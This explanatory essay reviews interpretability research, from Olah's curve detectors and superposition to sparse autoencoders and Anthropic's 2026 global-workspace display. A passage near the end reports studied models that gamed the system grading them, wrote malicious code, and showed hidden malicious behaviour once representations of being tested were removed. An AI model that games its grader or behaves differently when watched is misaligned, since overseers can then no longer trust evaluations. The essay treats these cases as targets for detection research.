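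Dataset examples show how a neuron responds to ordinary images. The photographs that most activated one of the ten, unit 379, included many clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves of a clearly different orientation, and images with no curve. The unit's activations separated these categories fairly cleanly. However, strong activations are very rare, and the unit responds at all in only 11 per cent of cases, so most of the images he classed as curves would fall among those that activated it weakly or not at all. The researchers attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves.

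They argued that frequency was the wrong measure, since a barely active neuron has little effect on later layers. They therefore multiplied each activation level by how often it occurs, which gives that level's share of the unit's average output. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent. Cammarata and colleagues explained the remaining 45 per cent as labelling errors and noise, and pictures of the attribution to unit 379 revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. But this check is not fully independent, because the attribution pictures depend on the unit's own weights. The unit's main inputs are line and curve detectors, so the pictures would tend to contain lines and curves.

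Synthetic examples avoid the labelling problem because the experimenter knows exactly what is in each image. Simple drawings of curves raised activations by up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. The neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour and brightness made little difference. Angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the researchers rounded the corners. These results rule out the clock hypothesis and make it unlikely that the neurons respond to any shape with an edge at the right angle, though nobody can draw every possible shape, and straight edges in a narrow band of orientations still activated the neurons somewhat. In the same drawings, barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift an activation by several standard deviations, and *Curve Detectors* describes the neurons as fragile.

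For the fourth argument, joint tuning, the researchers took photographs that activated one detector and rotated them. As that detector's activation fell, the activation of the detector for the next orientation rose. Ten unrelated neurons that happened to respond to curves would not show this pattern. The detectors covered the orientations unevenly, with two large gaps and some smaller ones. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two different orientations, cover some of the gaps.

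The remaining arguments come from circuits. The weights that feed the curve detectors implement a plausible procedure for finding curves. The larger weights show no sign that anything else activates the detectors, though the many small weights could still make them respond to something else. In the next layer, detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take input from the curve detectors in the expected way, so the network uses their output as information about curves.

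Both arguments depend on naming the neighbouring neurons correctly, which can be hard. Unit 406 in the next layer looked like a curve detector with odd responses at two other angles, until dataset examples showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. Cammarata and colleagues concluded that it was better called a tilted-circle detector, and acknowledged that such names involve judgment.

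### Rebuilding the detectors by hand

The seventh and most demanding argument is that researchers who understand how the network detects curves should be able to build a curve detector without training. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did this in *Curve Circuits* (2021). According to Olah's talk, a small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers. Rabiza summarizes the design in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024). Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at a particular angle, feed rough line detectors. These feed detectors for lines and early curves, which feed the final curve detectors.

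The researchers showed synthetic curves of many radii and orientations to both the trained and the hand-built detectors, which responded similarly. *Curve Circuits* describes the hand-built neurons as approximating the trained ones. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) counts this as reproducing the main findings from the trained model. Rabiza concludes that the researchers had broken the circuit down accurately.

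The experiment shows that the explanation isn't missing an essential step, because the copy would not have worked without it. Rabiza's conclusion needs more evidence, because two different procedures can give similar responses to drawn curves, so the match alone doesn't show that the trained network uses the program's procedure. The evidence for that is the copy together with the fifth argument, that the same procedure appears in the trained weights. Even with all seven arguments, Olah and colleagues did not rule out a rare second kind of image that activates the neurons.

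### A feature that nobody had predicted

Olah's team may have found curve detectors because they expected to. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) point out in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* that neuroscientists had already discovered curve-detecting cells in the visual cortex of animals, and that their use is easy to guess. High-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other, are a better test of looking at neurons first, because they puzzled the team before anyone could explain them.

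High-low frequency detectors have much in common with the curve detectors. They also form a family that covers different orientations, and researchers can examine them in the same ways, for instance by drawing artificial images that are detailed on one side and smooth on the other. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, Schubert and colleagues grouped the components that feed these neurons into a high-frequency factor and a low-frequency factor. The detectors, which once seemed mysterious, can therefore be described as comparing the two factors on either side of a boundary.

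The explanation came after the discovery, so it could be partly wishful. But tests with artificial images can contradict an explanation however it arose, and here they supported it.

### Other networks and other brains

The evidence for universality is much weaker. *Zoom In* shows curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network). Olah and colleagues also saw a couple of low-level features form in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They called this evidence anecdotal. Earlier studies had found neurons in different networks whose activations were correlated, but such neurons may detect different features, as a fur detector and a dog-body detector would. A proper test would identify the same features in many models, using methods as careful as those used for curves, and then check whether the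 same weights connect them.

*Curve Detectors* reports curve detectors in every vision model that Cammarata and colleagues had explored in detail, which extends the list but doesn't provide that test. It may be more informative that curve detectors in many models also respond to short lines perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. Nobody had predicted this or settled on an explanation. When neuroscientists used a process similar to feature visualization on a neuron in a macaque's visual cortex, one of the most activating images was a circular shape with lines projecting outward. A shared quirk is harder to dismiss than a shared ability that any visual system would need. However, wheels have spokes and clocks have marks around the rim, so the macaque and the networks could have learned the same pattern separately. Cammarata and colleagues called the evidence weak.

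High-low frequency detectors could test the claim in the other direction, from networks to animals. Some neuroscientists told Olah's team in 2020 that biologists might be able to look for these detectors. Olah and colleagues thought a successful prediction of this kind would be extremely strong evidence for universality.

Some evidence also suggests that the claim does not hold for every model. In his 2020 talk, Olah said that some models, such as those trained by reinforcement learning to play Atari games, seem mostly not to learn such meaningful features. The task or the training data may therefore determine whether these features appear.

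### The curve family after 2020

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1's early layers and tested the resulting features with the kind of synthetic curves that Cammarata and colleagues had used. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, while others responded to orientations that no single neuron covered. The network represented these additional curve detectors in combinations of neurons, so a search through individual neurons would miss them.

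Gorton also broke down one of the double curve neurons into features. The three main ones were two ordinary curve detectors, for different orientations, and a third feature that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that this third feature was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties on activity. In these, the double feature was weaker and the two ordinary ones were stronger. Gorton presents these results as examples, not as a systematic survey.

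In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, argue that both the neurons and Gorton's features are slices of one continuous object. Their method assigns a feature a block of several directions instead of a single direction. One block of 16 directions was active for curves of every orientation, and the pattern of activation within it showed the orientation. As a curve turned through a full circle, the activations traced a closed loop. About 59 per cent of the variation repeated once per turn, 18 per cent twice and 12 per cent three times. Fel and colleagues use the part that repeats twice to explain why some curve-detecting neurons respond to opposite orientations.

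The method assumes that features come in blocks, so finding one does not independently confirm that they do. Enough repeating components can also describe almost any pattern, which is why Fel and colleagues checked theirs against a random baseline. If they are right, the ten neurons still detect curves, and the evidence from drawings and rotated photographs holds. But the number of curve detectors would depend on how finely a tool divides a continuous range of angles, and the claim that a feature corresponds to a single direction would be wrong for the best-studied feature in the network.

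## Whether the examples are typical and whether the method scales

InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, and Olah's team needed two papers to explain ten of them. Those ten are weak evidence about the rest unless they are typical, and few teams could study every neuron in a large model so closely. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, raised both problems in a 2023 critique of the Distill articles and the work they inspired.

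### Clear pictures and chosen circuits

Casper compared the pictures at the top of *Feature Visualization*, which are easy to describe, with a sample from OpenAI Microscope, an online collection of such images. The sample was much less clear, and Casper, who often works with these images, considers it typical. But it came from a deep layer of a later network, Inception-v4, and Zimmermann and colleagues note that researchers had tuned the method mostly for InceptionV1. So some of the difference may be due to the network rather than the choice of examples.

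Olah's team did publish the other pictures, in an appendix to *Feature Visualization* that shows every channel in nine layers, from 3a to 5b. The team recommends layer 4c as the most rewarding place to start. By layer 4d some neurons react to several unrelated things, and in 5b the pictures become "mostly nonsensical collages". This supports Casper's view that the clearest pictures don't represent the whole network.

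Random sampling gives a fairer idea of the typical neuron. In a 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues drew 84 units at random from each of nine models. With photographs as references, viewers were right about 80 per cent of the time in the two-photograph test, so people can usually recognise something in the images that activate a random unit most. But even with photographs, scores dropped sharply in the harder version of the test, and units that were easy in the first version were not reliably easy in the second.

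Researchers have more circuits than neurons to select examples from. Casper objects that *Zoom In* presents a few coherent circuits without correcting for the many candidates in the network. If 1 neuron in 1,000 shows a misleading pattern by accident, a search of 10,000 neurons will find about ten, enough to illustrate an article. Two layers of 500 neurons each have 250,000 possible pairs between them, so the same rate would give 250 misleading connections. The usual correction is to demand stronger evidence as the search grows. A researcher who wanted to expect no more than 0.05 accidents among 10,000 neurons would have to accept only patterns with less than a 1 in 200,000 chance of arising by accident.

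Another remedy is to test a chosen example against new evidence, as the curve-detector study did with drawings, rotated photographs and a hand-built copy. Casper concedes that this study was thorough enough to leave little room for plausible doubt. But he objects that detecting curves is a simple task whose mechanism a person can guess, and that the work took a lot of expert labour. He thinks the hard part of interpretability is coming up with good hypotheses about mechanisms, and that the method could work on large models only if this step were automated.

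### A neuron with three apparent meanings

A neuron's top examples can mislead even when nobody selected the neuron for its clarity. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most activated individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. They used the same model each time, but what neuron 221 seemed to detect depended on where the sentences came from. With sentences from Quora, a question-and-answer website, it seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. With text from Wikipedia, its top examples described historical events and began with dates. With sentences from novels, they described people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or a coat.

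To see how common this was, two annotators looked for shared patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets had strongly activated anything. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, but in only 14 per cent of the sets drawn at random. But they also found one in 82 per cent of the sets for random directions, which are mixtures of neurons with randomly chosen weights. Across four collections of text, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

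Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT represents sentences. It gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences that score highest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of activation space, so the highest-scoring sentences differ between datasets. The researchers recommend inspecting a neuron with several datasets.

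The problem is probably less severe in InceptionV1. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions in that network often seemed interpretable, but less often than single neurons did. Still, a neuron inspected only with ImageNet photographs could appear to mean something different on other kinds of images. The curve detectors also responded to drawings of curves, which is some evidence that their meaning holds beyond photographs.

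### The signal of structure

Olah and Jermyn agree that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative research, but they argue that some hand-picked examples are still good evidence. They look for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern that cannot be noise or a measurement artifact and so must reflect something in the object being studied, even if nobody can explain it yet. Hooke may have looked at hundreds of dull things before he drew cells, but that would not make the cells less real. They see the weights between curve detectors the same way.

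Olah and Jermyn are right that selection matters less when a pattern is elaborate enough. Among 10,000 neurons, a one-in-a-thousand accident should occur about ten times, but the chance of finding a one-in-a-trillion accident is only one in a hundred million. Researchers must also rule out other sources of the pattern, which is often harder. Saliency maps, as they acknowledge, can look highly structured because they copy the structure of the photograph. Similarly, the patterns in BERT's top sentences came partly from the collections of text those sentences were drawn from.

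*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes applying the same method to a copy of the network with random weights as a direct check. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis that didn't correct for the number of places tested, they found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The paper collects similar results from interpretability, where sparse autoencoders, searches for circuits and several other methods have produced plausible explanations of random networks.

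The curve weights would almost certainly pass this check. The calculation uses no photographs, and independent random weights would not form arcs that rotate with the orientation of the neurons. But passing would show only that training put a structure there, not what the neurons at either end detect, which is why the curve study needed its other arguments. A striking example also can't show how common such neurons are, just as Hooke's drawing of cork couldn't show whether anything else was made of cells.

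### Cats, cars and dogs in the same neurons

Some neurons in InceptionV1 can't be correctly described by a single name. Unit 55 in the layer mixed4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and car fronts. Olah and colleagues considered whether it might detect something cats and cars share, but the optimized images show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than a shared feature. *Feature Visualization* had already described this neuron as a sign that neurons might not be the right units for understanding a network.

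A polysemantic neuron's weights are much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. A weight might be positive because cat faces help the network detect cats, or because car fronts help it detect trucks, and researchers can't tell which from the weight alone.

*Zoom In* describes how one such mixture arises. The layer mixed4c has a pure car detector, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had separated cars from dogs before it mixed them, so Olah and colleagues concluded that the mixing saves neurons for other tasks. They called this superposition.

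A small example shows how it can work. Take a simplified layer with two neurons whose values may be negative, and let it store three features as three directions at equal angles:

*A* = (1, 0), *B* = (−½, √3/2), *C* = (−½, −√3/2)

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the neurons' values by the numbers in that feature's direction, adds the products and sets a negative total to zero. If only *A* is present, the reading for *A* is 1. The totals for *B* and *C* are both −½, so their readings are zero, and two neurons have stored three features without error. If *A* and *B* are both present, the layer holds (½, √3/2), and the readings for *A* and *B* are each ½ instead of 1. This works only if the features rarely occur together, as dogs and cars rarely do in ImageNet photographs. In his 2023 talk, Olah described toy networks that packed five features into two dimensions once the features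 became rare enough.

He told the same audience that he was "very worried about superposition" but more optimistic about scale. Most ambitiously, he hoped to show that a model would never deliberately do some particular harmful thing in any situation. A rarely active feature, hidden in a mixture of neurons that nobody had examined, could make any such claim false. He saw promising approaches to scale, since AI systems might do much of the analysis and large networks might divide into modules or repeat a few simple patterns.

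Olah saw much more superposition in language models than in vision models. A photograph usually contains many vertical edges, but his name might come up once in a hundred million tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads). Features this rare almost never interfere with one another, so a model can represent many more of them. Superposition also made it hard to work on scale, because researchers did not yet have the units they wanted to study at scale.

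### Larger models do not have clearer neurons

A larger model has more neurons, so it might mix fewer features in each one. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in 2023 on nine vision models with 6.8 million to 89 million weights, trained on 1 million to 400 million images. None had units easier to understand than those of InceptionV1, the oldest design of the nine, and the newest designs did somewhat worse. Scale did not make individual neurons clearer in this range, but all nine models are small by current standards, and larger models may still be understandable in units other than neurons.

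The study also estimated that having people test all of the roughly 7,000 units it counted in InceptionV1 would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, or around $3.50 a unit. At that rate, testing the 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet would cost more than $100 million.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the human viewers with a program that measures how similar two images look. For each test photograph, the program calculates Δ, its average similarity to images that strongly activate the unit minus its average similarity to images that weakly activate it. It then estimates the probability of a correct choice as

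*p* = σ(0.16 × (Δ₊ − Δ₋))

where Δ₊ belongs to the strongly activating test photograph, Δ₋ belongs to the weakly activating one, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. The average of *p* over 20 such pairs is the unit's score.

The scores had a correlation of 0.80 with human results for individual units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allowed. An experiment with 236 participants confirmed that the scores also predicted which untested units people would find easiest and hardest. The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models and found that more accurate image classifiers tended to have less interpretable units.

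This is far more than any team could inspect by eye, but the score measures only whether the images that strongly activate a unit look alike. A unit could score well for the same reason that neuron 221 looked meaningful on Quora.

### From neurons to features, and from pictures to words

Researchers who wanted to avoid polysemantic neurons changed what they looked at. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's list of activations *x* as

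*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

where *b* is a constant list, each *d* is the direction of one feature, and each *f* is that feature's strength, which is usually zero. There can be far more features than neurons. A researcher then inspects the examples that activate a feature, much as Olah's team inspected those that activate a neuron.

Anthropic was still developing sparse autoencoders in June 2026 and called them a valuable tool. However, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which sparse autoencoders produced apparently interpretable features from language models with random weights, and other work in which they often failed to generalize. A long list of interpretable features is therefore weak evidence about what a model has learned, unless the same procedure gives clearly worse results on a copy of the model with random weights.

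Nobody can read millions of features, so researchers began using language models to write the descriptions. One model receives examples that activate a unit in another model and summarizes what they have in common. Zimmermann and colleagues note that a follow-up study questioned whether such descriptions are correct. Automation also does not remove the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found. A model given only Quora questions would probably describe neuron 221 as a detector of questions about songs.

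*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) also applied circuit analysis to an 18-layer language model by building a more interpretable replacement for it. For a given prompt, the researchers drew an attribution graph, which shows the active features and how much each contributed to later features and to the output. Researchers explore these graphs with interactive tools, much as readers of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* could explore a photograph of a Labrador. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations have since replicated and extended the method. Each graph covers only one prompt. It also describes the replacement model, so researchers still have to check the findings against the original.

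Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, uses another interactive display. It reads what a model represents at each step but does not trace a circuit. For each layer, the researchers calculated

*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*

where *h* is the list of activations in that layer and *h*_final is the list in the last layer, at the same token or a later one. *J* therefore estimates how a small change in the layer would affect what the model goes on to write, averaged over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a layer's activations by *J* and applying the model's own output step gives a ranked list of words. The display shows the top word for every token and layer, and a researcher can follow a chosen word through the model.

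When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five and introspect, words such as "halfway" and "done" appeared in the display, though neither was in the prompt or the answer. In other examples, the display showed that the model had detected a bug in code or identified a protein's function from its sequence. When the researchers suppressed these word-like representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

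The method takes its labels from the model's vocabulary, so nobody has to name a neuron by looking at pictures. But the standard version covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and it misses most of the model's features. Its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are also mostly noise. In 2018 Olah and Satyanarayan preferred pictures because words lose detail, and that objection applies to this method too.

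### Judging explanations by what they can do

Casper would judge all these methods by whether their explanations help people predict how a model will handle new inputs, control it by changing its weights, or replace it with a simpler program. In 2023 he thought mechanistic interpretability had not produced competitive tools for these tasks. The hand-built curve detectors come close to the last goal, but only for a tiny part of one network.

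Anthropic's 2026 paper partly answers Casper. Its researchers examined two models trained to behave badly. The display showed "reward" and "bias" in the one that exploited flaws in the system grading it, and "secretly" and "trick" in the one that tended to write malicious code. When the researchers removed representations of being tested, they sometimes saw malicious behaviour that had not appeared before. To meet Casper's standard, the display would also have to outperform other ways of finding such problems.

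*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a more fundamental reason to judge explanations by their usefulness. It cites exhaustive searches of toy models that found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour. A large network may contain several mechanisms that could each produce the same result, so an experiment that confirms one explanation may not rule out others. If the evidence can't identify one true algorithm, researchers can still ask which explanation best helps them predict and control the network.

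The paper recommends that researchers state in advance which questions the explanation must answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. For a curve circuit, one question might be how strongly a curve detector responds after they silence the line detectors that feed it. The researchers would then report the errors and the uncertainty, and compare the explanation with alternatives, including one fitted to a random network.

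This is much closer to Olah's approach, which tests explanations by editing weights, than a survey of satisfied users would be. The two views differ when incompatible explanations predict equally well. Researchers with either view would want more precise interventions, but a researcher who judges explanations by their use doesn't have to assume that only one explanation will survive.
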